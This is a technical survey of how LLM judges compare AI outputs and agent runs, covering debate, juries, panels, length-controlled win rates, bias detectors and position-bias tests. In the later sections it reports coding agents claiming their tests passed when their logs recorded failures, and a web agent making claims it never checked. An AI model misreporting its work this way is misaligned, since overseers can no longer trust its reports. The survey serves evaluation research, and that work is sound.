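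The experiment would need pairs of equally good answers where one is padded, pairs where the better answer is longer, and pairs where the better answer is shorter. An objective check, such as a test suite, should determine which answer is better, so that the labels do not share the judge's preference for length. If the lock removes verbosity bias, the judge should favor padded answers less under "record and task" than under "full access". If it still favors them under "record and task", the bias probably entered while it was collecting the evidence.

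Each comparison should also run several times in each order, to distinguish random variation from position bias. Ties should be reported separately, to distinguish abstentions from wrong choices. About 500 pairs per group would probably be enough to detect a loss as large as the one Singh found. The margin of error for the change in agreement was about 1.5 points with 1,500 pairs, so it would be about 2.5 points with 500.

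## Does it help to give criticism and judgment to different models?

Evidence lock splits a comparison into steps, but one model performs all of them. A developer can also give copies of one model different roles through their instructions, or divide the work among different models. Many systems described as using several judges only assign several roles to one model. A new role doesn't improve a model's ability to notice errors, even though it changes what the model looks for, so a model that misreads a test log as a critic will probably misread it again as a judge. A different model might read the log correctly.

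### Three arrangements

Some systems work like a trial. For the date bug, one advocate is told to defend Agent A's fix and another to defend Agent B's. A judge then reads both defenses, usually along with the fixes, and picks a winner.

Some systems use a committee of judges. Each judge gives a verdict with reasons, reads what the others wrote, and may then revise its verdict. After a few rounds, the system takes the majority verdict, the average score or the final view of one chosen judge. ChatEval, an early committee, gives its judges different personas. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, reports that ChatEval's verdicts correlate with human judgments roughly 10 to 16% better than a single judge's.

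In a review, several judges give verdicts without seeing each other's, so they cannot adjust their own to match. A separate model, often called a meta-judge, reads all the verdicts and either selects one or writes its own.

### Advocates before a jury

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, added a jury to the trial. The cheaper of D3's two protocols is Multi-Advocate One-Round Evaluation (MORE):

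1. Three advocates for each answer write defenses in parallel.
2. A model merges each side's defenses into one.
3. A judge scores the two merged defenses on criteria such as relevance, accuracy and depth.
4. Five jurors separately read the question, both answers and the whole debate, then vote. Each has a persona, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur.
5. The majority wins, and the judge's scores break any tie.

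Single-Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE) has one advocate for each answer. The advocates revise their defenses for up to five rounds, using the judge's feedback and the opponent's last argument. The debate stops early if the gap between the judge's scores stabilizes or the token budget runs out. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. The jury then votes as before.

The main experiment used GPT-4-Turbo for every role. The table shows agreement with human judgments on three benchmarks and the average number of tokens per comparison on MT-Bench.

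| Method | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 2,800 |
| D3 with MORE | 85.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 3,050 |
| D3 with SAMRE | 86.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 4,650 |

D3 scored 13 to 16 points higher than a single judge and used 3.6 to 5.5 times as many tokens, but the debate may not explain the gain. In a breakdown of MORE's results, one juror without a persona scored 72.5%, the same as the single judge. Either the advocates' arguments did not help that juror, or the juror did not read them and the experiment never isolated their effect. Five jurors without personas scored 81.3%, and adding personas raised this to 85.1%. The personas raised accuracy by 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing but only 0.5 points on objective ones such as coding, so they would probably help little with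 the date bug.

The size of the gain is also doubtful. The five personas agreed with each other on 89.5% of votes. Even if every disagreement were a 3–2 split with the majority in the right, the jury could beat its average member by only 7 points. The reported gain is 10.3 points, from 74.8% for one juror with a persona to 85.1% for five. The figures may come from different samples, or the lone juror may have been weaker than average. With Llama 3 70B as the evaluator on 100 questions, MORE scored 73.9%, barely ahead of ChatEval (73.1%) and 5.6 points ahead of a single judge.

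Harrasse and colleagues also offer a proof that several advocates separate two answers better than one. It treats each side's merged defense as the best of its k defenses, with G for the score of one defense:

M = max(G₁, …, G_k)

The proof assumes that defenses of the better answer tend to score higher, but this assumption is not enough. Suppose a defense of the better answer scores 20 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise, while a defense of the worse answer scores 20 with probability 0.8 and 10 otherwise. With one advocate each, the average gap is 1 point. With three each, both sides almost always produce a defense that scores 20, and the average gap shrinks to 0.07. More advocates could therefore help Agent B, whose report needs only one persuasive defender.

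The paper's abstract claims that D3 reduces verbosity bias, but its bias tests cover only answer order and a model's preference for its own family. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answer order was swapped rose from 81.7% for one plain juror to 94.8% for the full jury.

### Discussion compared with review

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested a committee and a review on the same 919 pairs of answers. In the two-member committee, a judge scored both answers, a critic that was encouraged to disagree replied, and the judge could then revise its scores. After three rounds, the judge's final scores decided the winner. In the review, a meta-judge read verdicts from two to four models.

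The researchers then changed the prompt by swapping the answers, lengthening one of them, adding a claim that most people preferred one answer, or asking for independent reasoning first. Consistency is the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the change. The table shows the swapping and lengthening tests on MT-Bench. Each judge debated a copy of itself, and each meta-judge read four other verdicts before writing its own.

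| Judge | Swap: alone | Swap: debate | Swap: review | Longer answer: alone | Longer answer: debate | Longer answer: review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 64.8% | 81.9% | 71.6% | 59.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 72.7% | 83.3% | 72.0% | 65.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.7% | 82.5% | 74.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

The first round of debate lowered consistency on all four tests for every pairing of judge and critic, and further rounds did not restore it. Review was about as robust to the changes as a single judge, with an overall loss typically less than 2%. Pooling more verdicts made review more consistent when the answers swapped places.

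Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. They may be right, but consistency also falls when verdicts become more random, and a debate contains several long replies, each of which could change the verdict. Unlike Lukassen and colleagues, Ma and colleagues did not subtract the verdict changes that occur by chance.

The choice of critic mattered a great deal. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a critic built with PINE, a method that removes position bias by changing how a model processes the order of its input. After three rounds, GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the order was swapped was 83.1%, compared with 64.8% when it debated itself and 79.3% when it judged alone. Adding the same model to a review's pool made little difference.

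### A strict judge and a lenient one

*Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry in Multi-Agent LLM Judges* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a committee in which one judge was told to be strict and another to be lenient. (The study of agreeable judges by Jain and colleagues has the same main title.) The judges scored a text from 1 to 5, read each other's scores and reasons, and revised their scores four times. The system then averaged their final scores. Six models each judged 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries.

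The error measure is the root mean square error (RMSE), where s is the judge's score and h the human one:

RMSE = √((1/n) × Σ (sᵢ − hᵢ)²)

Lower is better for RMSE, and higher is better for rank correlation. All figures are averages over the six models.

| Protocol | Essays: RMSE | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
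| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.478 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Debate, both neutral | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Debate, strict and lenient | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict and lenient, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

The single judge agreed with people more than any of the debates did. Only the lenient judge alone had a lower RMSE, probably because the single judge was already too harsh, but the lenient judge ranked the texts less well.

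The strict role caused most of the extra error. On its own, the strict judge scored essays 0.75 points lower than people did, while the lenient one scored them 0.09 higher. The average of the two would be 0.33 below people's scores, but the debate ended 0.59 below, so the lenient judge moved further from its original scores than the strict one did. Using two neutral judges removed nearly all the extra error on summaries and most of it on essays.

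Song and colleagues also hid the judges' scores from each other to test whether anchoring on them was adding to the error. Hiding the scores raised the error and left the two judges further apart, which suggests that sharing scores mainly helped them coordinate. Extra rounds did not help either, because the error on essays generally rose after the first exchange.

The effect of the strict–lenient debate varied widely between models. On essays, Gemma 3 27B was as accurate with the debate as when judging alone, while GPT-4o-mini's rank correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.32. Assigning the roles to different models didn't solve the problem. The error on essays was 0.75 with Gemma 3 27B as the strict judge and Qwen3.5-9B as the lenient one, and 1.14 with the roles reversed, compared with 0.53 for Gemma alone.

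For comparing two agents, the loss of rank correlation is more worrying than the lower scores, because it means the debate put texts in a worse order.

### Why voting can help when discussion does not

D3's jurors vote without seeing each other's votes, while the judges in the two less favorable studies respond to each other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) makes the same distinction and reports that panels usually help and debates often hurt.

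Independent errors partly cancel. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, give the formula for K judges that are each wrong with probability ε, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

Variance of the share of wrong votes = (ε(1 − ε) / K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If five judges' errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their average score is a fifth of a single judge's. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance is 84% of a single judge's, so the other four judges add little. Copies of one model are likely to share errors, and discussion can make any group's verdicts more alike. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, groups of three small models judged whether an answer was correct and critiqued each other's verdicts. Even the best group was less accurate than its strongest member alone, and the best group of different models lost 3.3 points.

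Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured the pressure to agree. Seven judges from seven providers decided whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then after reading the other six verdicts with reasons. One round raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy went only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Of the changed verdicts, 96% moved toward the majority the judge had seen. Shu had to drop about half of the 600 pieces because a judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which left mostly easier cases.

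Shu then varied what the judges saw before deciding again, using 280 pieces of code.

| What the judges saw | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdict, before any second look | 43% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
| The others' real verdicts without reasons | 90% |
| The others' real verdicts with reasons | 94% |

Most of the convergence therefore required no argument, and the real reasons added only about 4 points. One judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection because "the majority of reviewers" had accepted the code.

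Discussion also removed the dissent that could have flagged wrong verdicts. At least one judge dissented from 16 of the panel's 24 wrong verdicts before discussion, but after three rounds all 22 wrong verdicts were unanimous. Replacing one judge's vote with the result of a partial test run corrected a few majority verdicts before discussion and none afterward. A developer who can run some tests on the date fix should therefore do so before the judges read each other's opinions.

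### One critic and one adjudicator

A simpler design has one model criticize both agents' work and a different model read the criticism, check the work and decide. None of these studies compares that design with a single judge on pairs of agents' outputs. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) has a critic and a defender argue and a separate judge then decide, but it rates the safety of single responses. The meta-judges in *Judging with Many Minds* read complete verdicts, not criticism.

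Whether a critic helps depends on how often it rescues a wrong verdict and how often it spoils a right one. If the adjudicator alone is right with probability a, and the criticism corrects a share f of its wrong verdicts and reverses a share r of its right ones, then:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × r

Suppose the criticism corrects 30% of wrong verdicts and reverses 10% of right ones. An adjudicator that is right 60% of the time gains 6 percentage points of accuracy, and one that is right 80% of the time loses 2. A good adjudicator therefore needs a much more reliable critic to benefit, and the same critic could help on close pairs and hurt on easy ones.

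An adjudicator may find it hard to tell which criticism to trust. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied essay scoring in which one agent argues for a score range, an auditor challenges the argument and a third agent decides. They tested whether a model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its own words, could be used to detect serious flaws in its reasoning. The auditor's confidence was a poorer guide to such flaws (AUROC 0.63) than the first agent's (0.80).

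The evidence still favors some ways of giving criticism and judgment to different models. The critic should have neutral instructions and examine both outputs, since a strict stance biased the scores even after discussion. It should supply evidence without naming a winner, because verdicts without reasons were enough to sway other judges. For the date bug, it would quote the failing line from Agent B's test log, and the adjudicator would open the log to check. A single round of criticism is safer than a debate. The developer should also save the verdict the adjudicator reaches before reading the criticism, because a case where the verdict later changes is worth checking by hand.

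A direct test would run the same adjudicator under four conditions: no criticism, a request to look again, criticism from a copy of itself, and criticism from a different model. Without the request to look again, a developer could credit the critic with changes that the adjudicator would have made just by looking again.

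## Which other corrections reduce these biases, and what do they cost?

Evidence lock used two calls per verdict and more than tripled the number of tokens Claude wrote. An evaluator could use the same two calls to run an ordinary comparison once in each order. A two-step design is therefore worth using only if it works better than simpler corrections, which change the judge's prompt, combine repeated verdicts, adjust the final statistics or train a model to catch biased verdicts.

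### Changing the prompt

The easiest correction is to tell the judge to avoid the bias, but this seems to do little. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025), tried it with Llama 3.1 70B on pairs with a very short correct answer and a long wrong one. The judge's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.6%.

A rubric does not reliably help either. Soumik had judges score five criteria from 1 to 5 alongside their verdict. Agreement with people on MT-Bench changed by −1.0 to +2.2 points, depending on the judge, and no change was statistically significant. On LLMBar, the rubric lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 points.

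A long list of criteria can also make a judge more lenient about each one. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked judges whether a response broke a rule, first showing them that rule alone and then a set of rules that included it. Judges sometimes found a violation when shown the single rule but none when shown the set, and this happened more often as the set grew. Prompts for structured reasoning did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training of the judge did.

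### Keeping a verdict only if both orders agree

Strict consensus keeps a verdict only if the judge reaches it in both orders. Unlike the rule that Zheng and colleagues proposed, it treats a disagreement as an abstention instead of a tie. Two figures describe the result:

Coverage = pairs with a verdict / all pairs

Selective accuracy = correct verdicts / pairs with a verdict

*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) used strict consensus with agents that improve machine-learning code. The judge compares two proposed changes before the agent trains with either, and logged results show which change was better. Strict consensus reduced the spread between repeated runs of the benchmark from 5.1 to 1.7 points. Averaging two independent calls would have reduced it only to about 3.6 points (5.1 / √2), so the rest of the reduction probably comes from dropping pairs whose verdict depended on the order.

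A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. When an agent had not yet made any successful changes, the judges gave a verdict on 76% of pairs, and 82.8% of those verdicts were correct. After three or more successful changes, they gave a verdict on 85% of pairs, but only 56.9% of those verdicts were correct. Of all the later pairs, they were therefore right on about 48%, wrong on about 37%, and gave no verdict on 15%.

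Ji and Ding then gave the judges the outcomes of similar earlier attempts. Coverage on the later pairs fell to 77% and selective accuracy rose to 83.5%, so the judges were right on about 64% of all these pairs and wrong on 13%. The added evidence removed many errors that the consistency check had missed.

The downside of an abstention depends on what happens to the pair next. An evaluator can send it to a stronger judge or a person. Soumik instead counted disagreements as ties, and on LLMBar, where every pair has a winner, each of the five judges lost between 1.5 and 11.1 points of accuracy. Comparing every pair among five candidates in both orders takes 20 calls.

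### The "Combined Budget" strategy

Soumik compared nine strategies: a plain prompt, the rubric, step-by-step analysis, swapping the order, repeated calls to one model, a panel of different models, a reference answer and two combinations. In the cheaper combination, "Combined Budget", the judge gives rubric scores and a step-by-step analysis in response to a single prompt. It does this twice, with the order of the outputs swapped the second time, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts differ.

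The table shows each judge's results with the plain prompt and with Combined Budget. As before, a positive padding score means the judge preferred the longer text.

| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Accuracy on LLMBar | Padding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% | +0.24 → +0.36 |
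| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% | +0.40 → +0.32 |

The main MT-Bench analysis compares each of four strategies with the plain prompt for each of five judges, giving 20 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 20 would look significant by chance even if no strategy worked. Soumik therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on.

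The gains from Combined Budget for Claude (+11.5 points) and Gemini Flash (+7.5) remained significant after this correction. Llama's 4.5-point gain did not, nor did Flash's 4.7-point gain from swapping the order alone. Claude's 7.3-point gain from step-by-step analysis alone remained significant in a regression but not in a simpler paired test. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant gain from any strategy, though the study could reliably detect only effects of about 4 to 5 points or more.

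Part of Flash's gain may come from rating more pairs as ties. People labeled 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs as ties. Flash's ties rose from 17 with the plain prompt to 65 with Combined Budget, so it could match many more of those labels. On LLMBar, where ties cannot help, Flash gained only 1 point. More ties cannot explain Claude's gain, because its ties fell from 98 to 50.

Combined Budget did not reduce verbosity bias. Four of the five judges shifted toward the longer text, although some of these shifts could again be due to chance. The strategy is cheap, at about $0.001 per comparison with Flash and $0.015 with Claude, but an evaluator worried about Agent B's long report would need a different correction.

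### Panels of judges

A panel uses several models instead of repeated calls to one. According to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, a varied group of smaller models called the Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL) can beat a single leading model on several datasets, at up to seven times lower cost.

In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, because a panel cannot correct errors that its members share. With equal weights, three versions of one model could outvote two independent judges.

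UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment), a method from 2025, adjusts the ratings from a panel of judges without using human labels. A small neural network changes how far each comparison moves each judge's Elo ratings, and it is trained to bring the judges' ratings closer together. Because the method treats the panel's consensus as the truth, it can correct one judge that favors its own outputs, but not a preference for length that the whole panel shares.

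The voting rule should depend on which error the judges tend to make. The 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested accepted too much invalid feedback, and a majority vote caught only 19.2% of it. A "minority veto", which rejects an output if at least four judges vote against it, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. No voting rule could do much better, because all 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback.

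*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the opposite problem, false alarms, at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Only 0.6% of its judges' flags were correct. The company began to flag an output only if a judge failed it on every repeated run, changed some judge models, and softened the rubrics. These changes raised the share of correct flags to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of severe failures.

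### Length-controlled win rates

An evaluator can also leave the verdicts alone and correct the win rate computed from them. The best-known example comes from AlpacaEval, an early benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compared each chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They first fitted a logistic model to the verdicts:

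P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + φ × tanh(ΔL / σ) + d))

Here q is the difference in strength between the two models, and d adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. ΔL is the difference in length, σ is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. Because tanh levels off, a difference of 2,000 words has little more effect than one of 1,000 if both are large compared with σ.

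Setting ΔL to zero removes the length term. The length-controlled win rate is the average over all instructions of what remains:

P(model beats baseline at equal length) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + d))

Suppose Agent A is the baseline, and all tasks are equally difficult, so d is 0. On half the tasks, Agent B's report is as long as A's, and the judge picks B 45% of the time. On the other half, B's report is longer by a fixed amount, and the judge picks B 65% of the time. Agent B's raw win rate is 55%.

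The log-odds of B winning are ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20 at equal length, which is q, and ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62 when B's report is longer. Because the length difference is zero on half of the tasks and constant on the rest, B's longer reports exceed A's by two standard deviations of that difference. Since tanh(2) is 0.96, φ is (0.62 + 0.20) / 0.96, or about 0.85. Removing the length term leaves only q, so B's win rate is 45% and Agent A wins more often.

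On AlpacaEval, correcting for length made win rates much harder to manipulate. Depending on whether the baseline model was told to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the p-value for this improvement was 0.07. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the length it was told to write.

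The correction is misleading when length and quality are linked. In the example, B might write longer reports on the tasks where it does better work. A judge that ignored length would then produce the same 45% and 65%, and the correction would take away wins that B had earned. Xu and colleagues proved that verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish this case from length bias.

A developer could exploit this weakness. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The cut answers nearly always lost, and the regression attributed the losses to their length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Adding a small penalty on φ, so that the regression explains losses by strength before length, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

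Length control needs no extra calls, but it requires verdicts on many tasks, with length differences that vary from task to task. It also corrects only the overall win rate, so it cannot show which agent fixed the date bug.

### Regression against human labels

If people have already labeled some outputs, an evaluator can measure the judge's errors and correct for them. Jain and colleagues, a team based mainly at the National University of Singapore, did this for pass/fail verdicts. Rearranging the formula for the share of outputs that a judge accepts gives the valid share in terms of the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR):

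Valid share = (share accepted − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 87.6% of an agent's outputs, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. The estimated share of valid outputs is (0.876 − 0.75) / 0.21, or 60%. Dividing by 0.21 makes any error in the acceptance rate almost five times as large. Errors in the TNR matter too. If it were really 30%, the estimate would be 68%, so correcting for a lenient judge requires very accurate estimates of its error rates.

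Jain and colleagues estimated all these quantities together. Their 14 judges each assessed feedback from 14 models, giving 196 acceptance rates from which to estimate 42 unknowns: each model's valid share and each judge's TPR and TNR. The regression fits these unknowns to the acceptance rates, with a penalty for departing from the human labels. The table shows the largest error in a model's estimated valid share.

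| Method | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority, after repairing badly formatted verdicts | 4.8 |
| Minority veto, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression with no human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with labels for five models | 1.2 |

The 1.2-point error is less impressive than it looks. Only six models had human labels, so using five for calibration left one for testing. The figure is an average of errors on single models, while the veto's 2.8 points is its largest error across the six. The labeled models were also similar, with all but one having valid shares between 92.8% and 95.4%. Without any judge, guessing that each model's valid share equaled the mean of the other five would have been off by about 2.3 points on average.

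Labeling five models' feedback took about 200 person-hours. Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, recommends only 30 to 50 human-rated examples. That is enough to notice a badly broken judge. But if 7.5% of outputs were invalid, as in Jain and colleagues' data, 50 random examples would contain about four invalid ones, far too few to estimate a true negative rate (TNR). The evaluator would need to add known invalid outputs.

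### Training a bias detector

Developers can train a judge to be less biased, as EvalPlanner did, but not if they have access to the model only through a provider's interface. The Reasoning-based Bias Detector, which Yang and colleagues introduced, leaves the judge unchanged and trains a second model to check it:

1. The judge gives its verdict.
2. The detector reads the answers and the verdict, writes an analysis and states whether the verdict is biased.
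3. If the detector finds no bias, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge reads the analysis and decides again.
4. The process repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a fixed limit.

To create training data, the researchers altered answers or prompts in ways that might mislead a judge. They called a verdict biased if the judge had been right before the change and wrong after it. A larger reasoning model then explained each case, and the researchers kept the explanations that reached the correct label. They trained detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 1,670 of these examples.

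On the verbosity test, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 37 percentage points. GPT-4o improved from 71.6% to 91.2% and Llama 3.1 8B from 20.2% to 92.0%. But this test compares the bare final answer to a math problem, about two tokens long, with a wrong solution of about 139 tokens, and real agents' reports rarely differ this much.

Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. On LLMBar, the judges averaged 68.1% accuracy in the verbosity test on their own, 69.1% with the 8-billion-parameter detector and 79.2% with the 14-billion-parameter one. On JudgeBench, they averaged 70.5%, 72.6% and 77.3%. The smaller detector made some judges worse.

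The detector may partly work as a second judge, because its analysis compares the answers and can reveal which one is correct. GPT-4o's accuracy on the verbosity test rose to 76.4% when it received only the detector's statement that its verdict was biased, and to 91.2% when it received the full analysis. A fair test would compare the detector's analysis with an ordinary second opinion from a reasoning model of the same size.

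Running the detector added about 1.5 seconds and $0.0024 per example.

### What each correction costs

The table gives costs beyond a single plain verdict.

| Correction | What it can fix | What it leaves | Extra calls or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to avoid bias | Very little in the test above | Most of the bias | None |
| Strict consensus | Position bias and some random variation | Errors that are the same in both orders, and pairs without a verdict | One call per pair |
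| Combined Budget | Low agreement with people, for some judges | Preference for length | One call per pair, and longer replies |
| Panel of different models | Errors that the judges do not share | Shared errors | One call per added judge |
| Minority veto | Some leniency toward bad work | Errors that nearly all judges miss | 13 calls per output with 14 judges, and labels to choose the threshold |
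| Length-controlled win rate | The effect of length on a win rate | Single verdicts, and true links between length and quality | No calls, but verdicts on many tasks |
| Regression on human labels | A judge's average leniency | Single verdicts, and error rates that differ between agents | About 40 hours of labeling per model, plus verdicts from every judge |
| Bias detector | Verdicts swayed by length, order, tone or a claimed majority | Bias that the detector misses | One detector call, another judge call if it finds bias, and about 1,670 training examples |

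## How well do judges compare whole agent runs?

Researchers tested most of these corrections on short answers, which a judge can read in full. An agent's trajectory is much longer. In the coding sessions in *AgentLens*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made about 41 tool calls a session, and the judge is told in its prompt that parts of the transcript are missing to save space.

The agent's final message may also contradict the rest of its trajectory. Reviews of those Gemini sessions found overstated or uncheckable claims about testing in 13 of 32. In some, the agent reported that its checks had passed although its log recorded failures, as Agent B does with the date bug.

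*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem in agents that use websites by clicking and typing. According to an LLM judge, a Gemini agent's answer appeared to complete the task in 83.2% of runs. The agent had also seen the required evidence and kept its main claims within it in only 48.6% of runs. In one run, an agent waited on Coursera's home page for two steps, then recommended a data analytics course as suitable for beginners without opening the course's page. The recommendation was sensible, so a judge that read only the answer would probably have accepted it.

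A judge of trajectories can catch such errors because it can check the answer against logs, files and tests.

### Separate reviews, then a comparison

*AgentLens*, from the company Explyt, is a working two-step design in which the final judge keeps access to the sources. Coding agents work on Java projects while another language model plays the user. There are 16 scenarios, each run once with a relaxed user and once with an irritable one, so each agent produces 32 trajectories. The judging has two steps:

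1. A judge reviews each trajectory alone, on one dimension at a time: the end result, compliance with instructions, pitfalls such as loops and missing checks, pleasantness, or the use of tools. It writes a short review with quoted evidence and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. A pairwise judge receives both trajectories and both reviews for one dimension. It must treat the reviews as its main evidence and may consult the trajectories only for context or to verify concrete points. It gives a score from −5 to 5, where a positive score favors the second agent.

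For pitfalls, the score comes from a formula. Each agent's burden is:

Burden = Σ (severity points × frequency)

A low-severity pitfall counts 1 point, a medium one 3 and a high one 7, and the points double if the pitfall is repeated. An agent's burden is the sum of these points. A fixed table converts the difference between the two agents' burdens into a score. A difference of 3 or less is a tie, and a difference of 7 to 10 gives a score of 2, which is a modest win for the agent with the lower burden. Suppose Agent A repeated a harmless search error (low), while Agent B made one false claim about the tests (high) and changed unrelated code once (medium). Agent A's burden is 2 and Agent B's is 10, so Agent A wins with a score of 2.

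The pairwise judge can see the trajectories, but the published prompt tells it not to introduce aspects that the reviews lack or revise their assessments. It can therefore catch a misquoted error message, but it should not bring up a failed test that the first reviewer overlooked. This restriction could matter because judges are poor at noticing missing facts, as Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes. A looser rule would let the judge add a fault if it quotes the part of the trajectory where the fault occurred.

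The reviews have helped explain low scores. Kimi K2.6 came last on the benchmark, but 20 of 21 reviews of its tool use reported malformed tool arguments, which the researchers traced to a fault at the company serving the model. In another case, a comparison revealed a crash in the agent's software that was barely visible in the final answer.

The accuracy of the comparisons is less clear. The researchers ran only small, informal annotation experiments, in which the judge seemed to agree with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, and they left a formal study for future work. They also did not test a judge that compares the trajectories without the reviews, so *AgentLens* does not show whether the extra step improves the verdicts.

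Automated checks offer a partial test of the first step. Across 15 systems, the judge's scores for the end result correlated at 0.65 with the share of runs that passed these checks. But Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code passed most often (90.6%) and received 80 out of 100 for its end results, while Opus 4.7 in Explyt's own agent passed 81.2% of the time and received 94. Human labels would be needed to tell whether the judge credited qualities that the checks miss or scored Opus too high.

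### Does the order still matter?

*AgentLens* tested position bias by swapping the two agents in the prompt. Let s(A, B) be the average score with Agent A first, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Two quantities separate the agents from their positions:

Effect = (s(A, B) − s(B, A)) / 2

Residual = (s(A, B) + s(B, A)) / 2

If the judge adds a fixed bonus to whichever agent comes second, the bonus cancels out of the effect and appears in the residual. For the end results of Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5, the scores were −0.39 and 0.35, so the effect was −0.37 and the residual −0.02. The test covered that pair and a pair of GLM-5.1 runs, on all five dimensions. Every residual was within 0.04 of zero, a fifth of one step on the original scale.

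These residuals show that neither position had much of an advantage on average, but not how often individual verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If swapping the agents moved eight of the 32 verdicts toward the first position and eight toward the second by the same amount, the residual would be zero even though half the verdicts had moved.

The GLM-5.1 test also shows how much an agent's own runs can vary. Both sides used the same model, but their end results differed by 0.20, more than the 0.14 difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers ran one GLM-5.1 configuration five times, 16 of the 32 combinations of scenario and user passed the automated checks in some runs and failed in others, although the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. A judge can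 therefore correctly pick the better of two runs even when the agent that produced it is usually worse at that task.

*CodeHOI* (Park, Chang and Park, 2026) has the best figures on changes in single verdicts. Its agents write programs that simulate hands moving objects, for example to fold a towel or pour a drink. Four recent models each served as both agent and judge. The judges saw images of the finished simulations without knowing which model had produced them. Each judge compared 120 pairs (six pairings of the agents on each of 20 tasks) in both orders.

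The table also shows the average Elo rating that each judge's verdicts gave to the two Claude agents and the two GPT agents.

| Judge | Preference changed with order | Claude agents | GPT agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0% | 924 | 1,076 | 153 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.7% | 919 | 1,081 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.7% | 905 | 1,095 | 190 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15.8% | 885 | 1,115 | 230 |

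Presentation order therefore still affects how recent judges compare agents' work. These judges saw only finished results, so the rate of order sensitivity could be higher or lower for trajectories.

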